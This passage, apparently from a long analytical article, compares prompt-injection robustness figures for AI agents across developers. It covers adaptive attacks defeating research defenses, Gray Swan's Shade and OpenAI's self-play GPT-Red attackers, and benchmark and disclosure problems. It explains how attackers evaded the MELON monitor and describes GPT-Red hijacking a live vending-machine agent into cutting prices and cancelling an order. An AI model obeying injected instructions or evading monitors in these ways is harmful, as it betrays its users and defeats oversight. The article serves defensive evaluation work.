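| PIGuard | Detector that scans text for injections | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret key | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

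Most of the 12 defenses were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Adaptive attacks succeeded 98% and 100% of the time against the other two defenses, which target jailbreaks.

The attack on MELON shows how an attacker adapts to a defense. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time asking it only to summarize what its tools returned. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction must have come from the outside content, so MELON flags the action. An attacker who knew this wrote text that asked for the harmful action but told any system that was only summarizing to ignore the request. The agent then acted differently in the two runs, so MELON did not flag the attack.

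These results are strong evidence against the defenses but only indirect evidence about current agents. Most of the 12 defenses are research add-ons, and the tests differed too much for their success rates to be comparable. In the StruQ test, for example, the attacker only had to make the model print a set phrase, which is much easier than getting an agent to steal files. The automated attacker also saw the detectors' confidence scores, which an outsider might not have. However, the general finding doesn't depend on one team. Zhan, Fang and colleagues had already bypassed all eight defenses they tested, with success rates above 50%, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*.

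A test that ends too early can make a capable attacker look harmless. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, presents a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which an automated attacker sees each response and changes its approach. On the first turn alone, before it had learned anything about the target, the attacker succeeded between 0% and 1% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues also drew a lesson from image classifiers for developers who train their models to resist attacks. Training classifiers on a fixed collection of attacks failed as soon as attackers adapted. Classifiers became meaningfully robust only when the training generated new attacks as it went along, and then only against the kinds of attack it had generated.

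### The same 40 coding scenarios with a better attacker

The clearest retest of recent models is in Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1. Gray Swan had built a stronger version of Shade for coding, trained for longer and on more diverse attacks. Anthropic reported results for the old and new versions on the same 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in parentheses, the number of scenarios breached. All four models used thinking.

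| Model | Old attacker, no probes | New attacker, no probes | New attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |

Opus 5 went from second-best of the four models to worst. In the old results, its attack success rate was less than a third of Fable 5's, so a company using them to choose between the two would have picked Opus 5. With the new attacker, Opus 5 was slightly easier to hijack than Fable 5.

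Fallback to Opus 4.8 complicates these results, but it can't explain the new attacker's high success rate against Opus 5. In the old test, Opus 5 gave 43% of the valid responses itself and Opus 4.8 gave the rest. In the new test, only 9.07% of all attempts failed. If Opus 5 again gave 43% of the responses, the attacker succeeded against it at least 79% of the time, even if every failure was against Opus 5. The success rate against Opus 5 could be below 50% only if it had answered less than about 18% of the requests.

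The new results also give a rough rate for Opus 4.8. It answered about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and every successful attack in that test went through it. That means the new attacker hijacked Opus 4.8 in nearly nine out of ten of the attempts it answered. In July, the attempt-level rate in coding had been about 13 times as high for Opus 4.8 as for Opus 5. Against the new attacker the two models look about equally vulnerable, so little of that improvement seems to survive. (The comparison isn't exact, because Opus 4.8 received only the requests that a classifier had diverted.)

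Anthropic doesn't name the models that the new attacker practiced on. If they included Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but not Sonnet 5, some of the gap between Sonnet 5 and the two Opus models comes from that practice. Even then, an attacker who practices on Opus 5 could learn to hijack it in nearly every attempt, and anyone can buy access to the model.

Fable 5.1 produced the most encouraging result. None of the 2,826 requests it answered itself led to a successful attack, although the new attacker breached 38 of the 40 scenarios through the fallback model. The new sample is much larger than the 369 requests Fable 5.1 answered with the old attacker. Some attacks did succeed against Fable 5 and Opus 5 themselves.

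This result does not show that Fable 5.1 is immune. As in the old test, the model may have faced only the milder attacks because of the classifier. Fable 5.1 was also new, so the attacker had probably been trained only against older models. Gray Swan could settle both points by training Shade directly against Fable 5.1 with the misuse classifiers off. In the browser test from the same card, at least a few attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 itself.

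Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate with both attackers, and Anthropic tested it without any fallback, so the figures describe the model alone. With thinking, its rate still rose about 65-fold with the stronger attacker, from 0.3% to 19.47%, and the number of breached scenarios rose from seven to 36. Without thinking, the rate rose from 0.15% to 40.30%, so the benefit of thinking appeared only with the stronger attacker. Thinking made little difference for Opus 5, whose rate was slightly lower without it, at 84.94%.

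### What the probes stopped

Prompt injection probes cut the new attacker's attempt-level success rate by 80% for Opus 5, 77% for Fable 5.1 and 61% for Fable 5. With probes on, Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate of the four models.

For Sonnet 5, the probes cut the rate by only 19%. Attacks that get past Sonnet 5 may look so little like injections that they usually get past the probes too. Or Sonnet 5 may respond less to the warnings that the probes add. Anthropic doesn't report how often the probes flagged the attacks on each model, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

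Probes barely reduced the number of scenarios breached. With probes in place, the new attacker still got through at least once in 35 to 40 of the 40 scenarios, depending on the model. The probes are a serious obstacle to someone who can plant only one text, but a much smaller one to someone who can plant 200.

Anthropic didn't report results for the new attacker against full auto mode, so the rates for people who use that mode could be far lower than the ones in the table.

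The new version of Shade also covers only coding. There has been no comparable retest of the large fall in attack success rates for computer use from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5. For browser use, the closest equivalent is the August retest of Opus 4.5, but it used different scenarios as well as better attacks.

These results also change how to read Anthropic's later comparison of Opus 5.5 with Opus 5. The new attacker breached Opus 5 in all 40 coding scenarios, so it would not be reassuring if Opus 5.5 only matched it in coding.

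### GPT-Red, an attacker trained by self-play

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which an attacker and defenders learn by competing. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a genuine failure, such as a successful injection. The defenders, a varied group of language models, earn a reward for both resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. If they didn't have to finish the task, they could earn the reward by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks.

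Each training scenario specifies what GPT-Red controls, such as part of a file, a banner on a web page or the body of an email. The training used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest runs for refining a model after its initial training. This is close to what Nasr and colleagues recommended, and Milad Nasr and Kai Xiao coauthored both that paper and OpenAI's paper on GPT-Red.

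OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios that were copied from Gray Swan's competition for indirect attacks and were not part of GPT-Red's training. Human red-teamers found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 13% of the scenarios, and GPT-Red found one in 84%. Again, only the attacker changed, which suggests that the human results greatly understated how vulnerable GPT-5.1 was.

The comparison may exaggerate GPT-Red's advantage over people. If the human attacks came from the original competition, the participants had 13 models to choose from, and GPT-5.1 joined only halfway through. OpenAI also doesn't say how many attempts each side had. In the 2025 experiments by Nasr and colleagues, people did better than an automated search on a selected set of scenarios and defenses. The human participants together succeeded in all of them, and the search succeeded in 69%. The search was a far smaller effort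 than GPT-Red, so the two results don't conflict, but they make it risky to assume that either people or programs are always the stronger test.

GPT-Red also attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It received a description of the system and practiced on a simulation, where it could see what the agent did. It then used its best attacks on the live machine and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the agent to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and canceled another customer's order.

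OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, and had used GPT-Red's weaker predecessors in the same way for each major model since GPT-5.3. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a type of attack called "Fake Chain-of-Thought," which imitates a model's own reasoning. OpenAI reports that these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that, on its hardest test of direct prompt injection, Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier.

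Both results are for direct attacks, so they don't show how much harder it became to hijack the agent through a web page or an email. The first result is also for an attack that OpenAI already knew about and could train against. It shows that OpenAI can greatly weaken a type of attack after finding it, which is useful, but a new type could still work as well as this one did on GPT-5.1. OpenAI says that further training of its attackers has already found new threats that can break existing models.

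OpenAI tested whether the improvement came from Sol simply refusing more. Sol's general capabilities were unaffected, so that doesn't seem to be the explanation.

### When the attacker also trained the model

Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure is hard to interpret because the model had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so it may resist them better than it resists other attacks.

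OpenAI partly addresses this by using environments that it held out of training. Those tests show whether Sol can resist GPT-Red in an unfamiliar setting, but not whether it can resist an unfamiliar attacker. GPT-Red may reuse certain tricks in every setting, and Sol may have learned to recognize them.

The order of training matters too. GPT-Red had finished training before OpenAI used it on GPT-5.6. It could still revise an attack after seeing Sol's response, but it had not trained over a long series of games against Sol, as it had against earlier defenders, so the defender adapted last. A fairer test would resume GPT-Red's training against the finished model, or train a new attacker from scratch, and then measure the success rate.

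When Trajectory Labs tested Sol in Codex without Auto-review, attacks succeeded about five times as often as GPT-Red's indirect attacks. The two tests differ in more than the attacker, so we can't attribute the whole gap to Sol's training. But the gap does show that a success rate measured with GPT-Red shouldn't be taken as a model's resistance to attackers in general.

Training on more prompt injections can leave agents easier to hijack, according to research described in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026). A large collection of attacks can consist mostly of one attack repeated with small changes, so the number of attacks a model was trained on is a poor measure of how many different kinds it can resist.

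Anthropic's tests may also be partly circular, since it trains new models on attacks that worked against earlier ones. The new version of Shade was a useful check because it used attacks that the models had apparently not learned to resist.

### A week of paid attacks

People can provide an independent check on automated attackers. Gray Swan's one-week paid contest for the Sonnet 5 system card, known as a bug bounty, covered three surfaces. The Claude models ran with thinking and without added safeguards. Anthropic reports these shares of successful attempts:

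| Model | All surfaces | Tool use | Coding | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.19% | 0.35% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.19% | 0% | 0.41% | 0.07% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1.41% | 0.83% | 3.3% | 0.45% |

Across all surfaces, 3.08% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.5 and 6.66% against Gemini 3.5 Flash. The highest rate for any model in the contest was 14.29%.

Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 on all three surfaces, not just coding. The size of the improvement is uncertain because each surface had only three or four scenarios. The scenarios were new, so neither model had an advantage from familiarity with the test.

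The low absolute rates mean less. Participants had a week and started without knowing the scenarios, and their early failures count in the total. They also couldn't prepare attacks for a particular model, because Gray Swan had hidden the names. The coding results for two of the same models show how much higher the rates go when the attacker has practiced:

| Attacker | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
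| Bug bounty participants | 0.41% | 0.1% |
| Old version of Shade | 7.03% | 0.31% |
| New version of Shade | Nearly 90%, as the fallback for Fable 5.1 | 19.47% |

Sonnet 5 was harder to hijack than Opus 4.8 in all three tests, so its advantage in coding is probably real. The gap was four- to fivefold with the new version of Shade, close to the bounty's figure, so the old version probably exaggerated it. But both models' absolute rates varied between tests, and a buyer who had relied on the bounty alone would have expected fewer than one attack in 200 to work on either.

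Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 includes no later bounty round, so it has no evidence of this kind for Opus 5 or the Fable models. Outside companies continue to test newer models. The security company PromptArmor reports in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks succeed against leading models from every developer, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. It bases the attacks on ones seen in the real world and sets them in long office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to emphasize them.

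### How much practice should an attacker get?

Anthropic accepts that fixed attack sets can give false reassurance, citing *The Attacker Moves Second*. But it argues that the new version of Shade represents "a highly permissive threat model," meaning it gives the attacker unrealistic advantages. Shade practiced on the exact test scenarios and then had 200 attempts at each, while real attackers usually can't practice on the victim's setup and risk detection whenever they fail. Anthropic still considers the test useful and plans to adopt it as its main coding benchmark.

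Repeated attempts matter little against Opus 5 without probes, because 90.93% of attempts succeed and an attacker usually needs only one. They matter more against Sonnet 5, where an attacker would need about five attempts on average, and against Opus 5 with probes, where the number is similar.

The point about practice is stronger, but it depends on the product. A company's private agent, with its own instructions and tools, is hard to copy. But Claude Code is a public product that many people use with its default settings, so an attacker can install it, practice on their own machine, and plant the finished attack in a public code repository. The victims would see no failed attempts, though Anthropic might notice the practice in its own traffic. In OpenAI's vending machine experiment, the attacker likewise practiced on a simulation before attacking a live target. Johann Rehberger's attack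 on Opus 5 in auto mode suggests that an individual researcher can also achieve a high success rate with at least one attack.

The new version of Shade knew exactly what the victim would ask the agent to do, which a real attacker wouldn't know. That advantage may have raised its success rates a lot or only slightly. The attacks in CAISI's 2025 retest carried over to unfamiliar tasks. Running the new Shade on 40 unseen coding scenarios would show whether its attacks do too.

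The academic standard is even more demanding. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with large computing resources because they want to know whether a defense works at all, not how much computation it takes to break. They accept that a defense can be secure because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, as in cryptography. But they argue that a defense shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can defeat it in a day.

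This is the right standard for a claim that a model is immune to prompt injection, and none of the models that faced the new Shade can be shown to meet it, though Fable 5.1 comes closest. The standard is too strict for estimating the risk to an ordinary user, since few attackers will spend what Gray Swan or OpenAI spent. A model that forces attackers to spend a million dollars is much safer in practice than one that forces them to spend a hundred, even if both can eventually be hijacked.

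Neither company has published the figures needed to measure that kind of progress. Anthropic says that the new Shade trained for longer, but not how much longer or at what cost, so it is unclear how much extra effort it took to raise the success rate against Opus 5 from 2.68% to 90.93%. If it took a few hours of extra computing, the low rate offered almost no protection, but if it took specialists months of work, most criminals may still be unable to attack Opus 5 successfully.

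If Gray Swan leaves its Shade attacker unchanged while Anthropic trains new models to resist similar attacks, the attack success rate on the new benchmark will fall, as it did on the old one. A fall from 90.93% would be convincing evidence of progress only if Gray Swan kept retraining Shade against each new model.

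## Comparing rates from different developers

Most comparisons of different developers' prompt injection rates are worthless because the figures come from different tests. Comparisons on Gray Swan's IPI benchmark are the main exception. In both July and September 2026, Anthropic's best model on this benchmark had about one-eighth the attack success rate of the best model from any other developer, but by September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had come close to some of Anthropic's other models.

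### GPT-5.6 Sol against Claude Opus 5

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5 came out about two weeks apart in July 2026. Each has a long list of published attack success rates, so a careless writer can make either model look safer:

| GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Apparent winner | What doesn't match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0%, connectors | 3.70%, browser, no safeguards | Sol | Known attacks against attacks by professional red-teamers, on different surfaces |
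| 0.05%, direct attacks by GPT-Red | 0.2%, IPI benchmark, one attempt | Sol, fourfold | Direct attacks against indirect ones |
| 3.77%, indirect attacks by GPT-Red | 90.93%, coding, new version of Shade | Sol, 24-fold | An attacker that helped train Sol against one that practiced on the test scenarios |
| 9.0%, search and function-calling | 0%, browser, auto mode | Opus 5 | A rate that may describe the model alone against one for a finished product |
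| 20.0%, IPI benchmark, within 15 attempts | 0.2%, IPI benchmark, one attempt | Opus 5, 100-fold | Fifteen attempts against one |

The third pairing is especially unfair because it makes Anthropic look worse for publishing the result of a much harsher test. If buyers compare figures this way, a developer's best strategy is to report only the results of easy tests.

The last pairing is easy to fix, since both figures come from the same benchmark. With one attempt, Anthropic reports success rates of 3.1% against Sol and 0.2% against Opus 5. Within 15 attempts, the rates are 20.0% and 2.0%. Opus 5 does better either way, but its lead is about 15-fold on one attempt and tenfold within 15. (The 0.2% is rounded, so the first ratio could be anywhere from 12 to 21.)

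The ratio between two models' attack success rates usually shrinks as the attacker gets more attempts, because no rate can exceed 100%. On the older Agent Red Teaming benchmark, the rate against Opus 4.5 reached 63% within 100 attempts. According to The Decoder, rates for rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 went as high as 92%. If that figure also covers 100 attempts, it is less than 1.5 times the rate for Opus 4.5. A company with the more resistant model can therefore make its lead look bigger by quoting single-attempt rates, while a rival can make the gap look smaller by quoting rates for 100 attempts.

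A mismatched comparison can still be valid if the mismatch works against its conclusion. Anthropic points out that one attempt against Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 attempts against Opus 5 (3.1% versus 2.0%). The extra attempts put Opus 5 at a disadvantage, so the comparison supports Anthropic's claim more strongly than one with equal attempts would.

Even within one company, different tests can rank models differently. These are the attack success rates for the three versions of GPT-5.6:

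| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, indirect attacks, per attempt | 3.77% | 3.32% | 2.94% |
| Search and function-calling | 9.0% | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| IPI benchmark, within 15 attempts | 20.0% | 30.4% | 43.9% |

The GPT-Red rates, which TechRepublic reported in August, put the models in the opposite order from the IPI benchmark. Luna had the lowest rate in OpenAI's test but the highest in Gray Swan's, where its rate was more than twice Sol's. One possible reason is that OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so the small differences that remain on that test may not predict how the models would do against other attackers. Since the two tests rank three closely related models differently, comparing Sol's rate on one test with Opus 5's rate on another is unlikely to show which model is more resistant.

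Similar names and terms also cause confusion. SHADE-Arena, which appears in VentureBeat's comparison of developers' security disclosures, tests whether a model can complete a suspicious task without a monitor noticing. It is unrelated to the prompt injection rates measured with the attacker called Shade. The same article cites a test of GPT-5.2 by the security company Promptfoo, in which the success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacker could continue over several turns. VentureBeat correctly labels those attacks as jailbreaks, but a reader looking for an OpenAI figure to compare with Anthropic's prompt injection rates could easily mistake the 78.5% for a prompt injection rate.

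### The ranking on the IPI benchmark

The table shows the attack success rate within 15 attempts on two versions of the IPI benchmark. The September version was larger and probably harder, so rates are comparable only within a column.

| Model | Developer | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | – | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Mythos 5 (July), Fable 5 (September) | Anthropic | 2.6% | 6.5% |
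| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% | – |
| Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | – | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% | – |

Anthropic published all the July figures and the September figures for its own models and Gemini 3.7 Flash. It reported rates of 24% to 53% for most other developers' models. The September figures for Astra and Sol come from OpenAI, which, like Anthropic, allowed 15 attempts per scenario. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks and Anthropic used 1,804, all drawn from Gray Swan competitions in the same two quarters, so the two sets of results should be close to comparable.

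Anthropic wrote on September 1 that all the Claude models were substantially more robust than other frontier models. OpenAI released Astra two days later. Astra's rate of 8.5% is far above Fable 5.1's 1.0%, but only about a third higher than Fable 5's 6.5%. The test has 37 scenarios, and adding one in which the attacker always succeeds would raise Fable 5's rate by more than that two-point difference.

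*GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by the German IT consultancy ctsd, compares Astra's 8.5% with Opus 5's 4.8% and calls Opus 5 noticeably better. This comparison is fairer than any in the first table, since both rates cover 15 attempts on nearly the same attacks. The 8.5% is the average chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, which corresponds to roughly 0.6% per attempt. However, ctsd describes it as the share of tested scenarios in which Astra fails, which sounds as if about one attack in 12 gets through.

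The same article contrasts the 8.5% with Astra's 99.99% resistance to direct attacks, which makes indirect attacks look 850 times as successful as direct ones. But the 99.99% comes from GPT-Red, and OpenAI's matching figure for indirect attacks is 99.79% resistance. By those two figures, indirect attacks are still about 21 times as successful.

Some row labels don't fully describe what was tested. In September, an older fallback model answered in 60% of Fable 5's runs, so the 6.5% is mostly a result for that older model. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, while Gray Swan tested the Claude models without protections specific to prompt injection. Astra may have had protections that Opus 5 lacked.

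Not every model's rate covers the whole test. Gray Swan didn't run Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 on the computer-use scenarios, which were the hardest ones for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Without those scenarios, Fable 5.1's rate would have been 0.3% or less instead of 1.0%.

Newer results suggest that the September order is already out of date. PromptArmor says its benchmark FrontierBreach is the only one it knows of in which any attack succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google released in November. If so, Google's newest models may be much harder to hijack than Gemini 3.7 Flash. In Gray Swan's November competition, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest of 24 models to break, and only 0.3% of attempts against it succeeded. But this result can't be added to the table, because Gray Swan's competitions collect jailbreaks as well as prompt injections.

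Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website, now has reports on 78 models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. It also lists a prompt injection benchmark, so buyers no longer have to rely only on charts from the developers. Rates from the current version, 2.0, are comparable with those in the July or September system cards only if the scenarios and attacks are the same.

### Could the tenfold gap be an artifact?

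The July gap between Sol and Opus 5 was large, but the benchmark has several weaknesses that could affect it.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in a chart that put its own models first, and it decided which results to include. That can't explain Sol's high rate, because OpenAI later published an even higher one, 27.0%, on the larger version. Muse Spark's 16.5% and Gemini 3.7 Flash's 9.2% have less outside support, since both come from a competitor. VentureBeat reviewed Meta's disclosures and found no system card for a closed model.

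**Safeguards on public endpoints.** Gray Swan tested other developers' models through the same public services that customers use, which may include safeguards. Those safeguards could only have lowered the models' rates, unless they made an attack easier. In July, the Claude models had no added safeguards. If Sol had some, the gap without them would be larger than tenfold.

Testers who use a public endpoint also can't always tell which model is answering. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI in June 2026, reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the service refused some of their test prompts and sent others to Opus 4.8. On one coding benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. An outside ranking could easily have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers. This is a reason to ask for fallback rates in future comparisons,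 though it doesn't affect the July comparison of Opus 5 with Sol.

In July, Anthropic marked only Gemini 3.1 Pro as a former target in the source competition, so the bias against former targets doesn't apply directly to Sol or Opus 5. It could still apply indirectly. If many of the attacks had succeeded against older OpenAI models, they might work better against Sol than against Opus 5.

The old version of Shade seems to have exaggerated the coding gap between Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 in a similar way. Where the attacks came from could therefore explain a good part of a tenfold gap.

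It probably doesn't account for most of this gap. In Gray Swan's bug bounty, where people attacked each model directly, the success rate across all three surfaces combined was 3.08% against GPT-5.5 and 0.19% against both Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, a 16-fold difference. The bounty had only 11 scenarios. It also tested GPT-5.5 rather than the newer Sol, but those two models had almost the same rate on the IPI benchmark.

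**Access to the attacks.** A company that trains on a benchmark's attacks can lower its rate without making its model much more resistant to other attacks. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the developers that helped design the original competition. Anthropic and OpenAI could each have received almost half of the original attacks, so neither had a big advantage over the other in the number of attacks. OpenAI also had an internal copy of the competition's environments and ran GPT-Red on it.

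Suppose Sol and Opus 5 were equally resistant to new attacks, and Anthropic had trained Opus 5 to resist only the exact attacks Anthropic received. This training would produce a tenfold gap only if those attacks included nine-tenths of the attacks that would otherwise have worked on Opus 5, and if OpenAI gained nothing from the attacks it received. That seems unlikely for the July version, which used new scenarios. A smaller advantage is quite possible, because the attacks that beat a company's last model are especially likely to work on its next one.

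If the training also taught Opus 5 to resist attacks Anthropic had never seen, the resulting lead would be a real improvement. Unequal access could matter more for developers outside the partnership, but it doesn't determine the ranking. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate of any rival model on Anthropic's September chart, even though Dziemian doesn't name Google as a partner.

**The choice of scenarios.** A rate of 2.0% averaged over 28 scenarios is equivalent to about half of one fully vulnerable scenario. If attackers had always succeeded against Opus 5 in one more of the 28 scenarios, its rate would have been about 5.6%, and Sol's disadvantage would have fallen from tenfold to less than fourfold. Gray Swan's addition of nine scenarios had a similar effect. On the September version, the rates were 4.8% for Opus 5 and 27.0% for Sol, a 5.6-fold gap. Opus 5 was also running with fallback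 by then, but its lead over Sol is clearly better established than the tenfold size of that lead.

Sol and Opus 5 both faced fixed attacks rather than an attacker that adapted to each model, and this is the most serious weakness of the comparison. Opus 5's large lead over Opus 4.8 in coding seems to have mostly disappeared against the new version of Shade. The gap between Sol and Opus 5 could also disappear if someone trained a strong attacker against each of them.

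The bounty is evidence that Anthropic's lead over OpenAI holds up against a week of human attacks, but not that it would hold up against an attacker like the new Shade. Gray Swan could test this by training such an attacker against each company's latest model with the same computing budget. Until someone does, the IPI ranking is good evidence of how well models resist attacks that criminals copy from elsewhere, but only weak evidence when an attack is designed for a particular model.

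### Models or products?

A fair comparison also depends on what the buyer plans to use. A company building its own agent on a bare model needs results for the models it is considering, tested without safeguards and in the same agent software. Someone choosing between Claude Code and Codex needs results for the two products with their normal safeguards, even though their software differs.

The Trajectory Labs test is the closest published comparison of finished products. With each company's automatic checks on, attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against Sol in Codex and never against three Claude models. But Anthropic paid for the test and published the result, and OpenAI has since updated its check, so a repeat with current versions and a different sponsor would give buyers better evidence.

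Both kinds of comparison should also include how many ordinary tasks the agent completes, because an agent that stops whenever it sees an instruction in an email would have a very low attack success rate but be almost useless.

### What a comparable disclosure would state

The four developers that VentureBeat compared are far from sharing a common reporting format. VentureBeat took Anthropic's figures from a 244-page system card, while Google splits its safety reporting between a model card and a separate report on its safety framework. Meta offers a set of safety tools with its open-weight models.

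A common format could be short. The table lists the minimum a reader needs to compare two rates, and what OpenAI and Anthropic each provided for one test in their September 2026 system cards.

| What to state | OpenAI: GPT-Red, indirect attacks on Astra | Anthropic: browser attacks on Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Surface and agent software | Outside content read by an agent, with no breakdown | Browser use in Claude Cowork |
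| Number of scenarios | Not stated | 110 |
| Attempts, and what the rate counts | Average per query, with no total | 10 per scenario, with rates for attempts and scenarios |
| Attacker, and the model it practiced on | GPT-Red, whose approach OpenAI also used to train Astra | Professional red-teamers, with attacks developed against Opus 4.7 |
| Safeguards | Not stated | Results with none and with auto mode |
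| Model settings, including fallback | Not stated | Thinking on, high effort, with fallback rates |
| Uncertainty | Not stated | Not stated |
| An older model run on the same test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 |

Anthropic provided seven of the eight items, and OpenAI fully provided only two. Anthropic's fuller disclosure lets readers find the problems with its figures, but it doesn't make its model safer. Most of the faults in Anthropic's tests are public only because Anthropic and Gray Swan disclosed them.

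Neither company gave margins of error for these tests, although both give them for other tests. Anthropic gives them for the election tests in the same system card, and it notes under its prompt injection tables that it highlighted the best scores without taking margins of error into account. OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for its fixed jailbreak tests. Margins for prompt injection tests should account for the small number of scenarios as well as the number of attempts. Otherwise a test with 14 scenarios and 2,800 attempts will look much more precise than it is.

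Including the older model lets readers connect one disclosure to the next. If OpenAI and Anthropic each also tested the other's previous model, readers could compare the two companies on both sets of tests. Sol's results on Anthropic's browser test, for example, would show how much of the difference in published rates comes from the test. Developers already do something similar on the IPI benchmark, but Gray Swan runs the tests.

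Complete disclosures don't make different tests equivalent. They let readers reject bad comparisons, but a good comparison has to change one thing at a time. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) describes a method that does this with adaptive attacks, from a study of 14 models.

Governments have already helped with common tests. CAISI worked with the UK AI Security Institute, Gray Swan and several developers on the IPI benchmark. CAISI also runs HijackEval on models from different companies, but some of those models had safeguards and others didn't, so the results have the same problem as comparisons based on public endpoints.

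Unlike a common test, a common reporting format would also cover the tests that developers run privately. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI could both accommodate such a format. Anthropic has a compliance framework for these two sets of rules. In the Fable 5.1 card, it uses that framework to set thresholds for its test of harmful manipulation, but cites no such thresholds for prompt injection. Regulators could start by asking for the eight items in the table, without first agreeing on an acceptable attack success rate.
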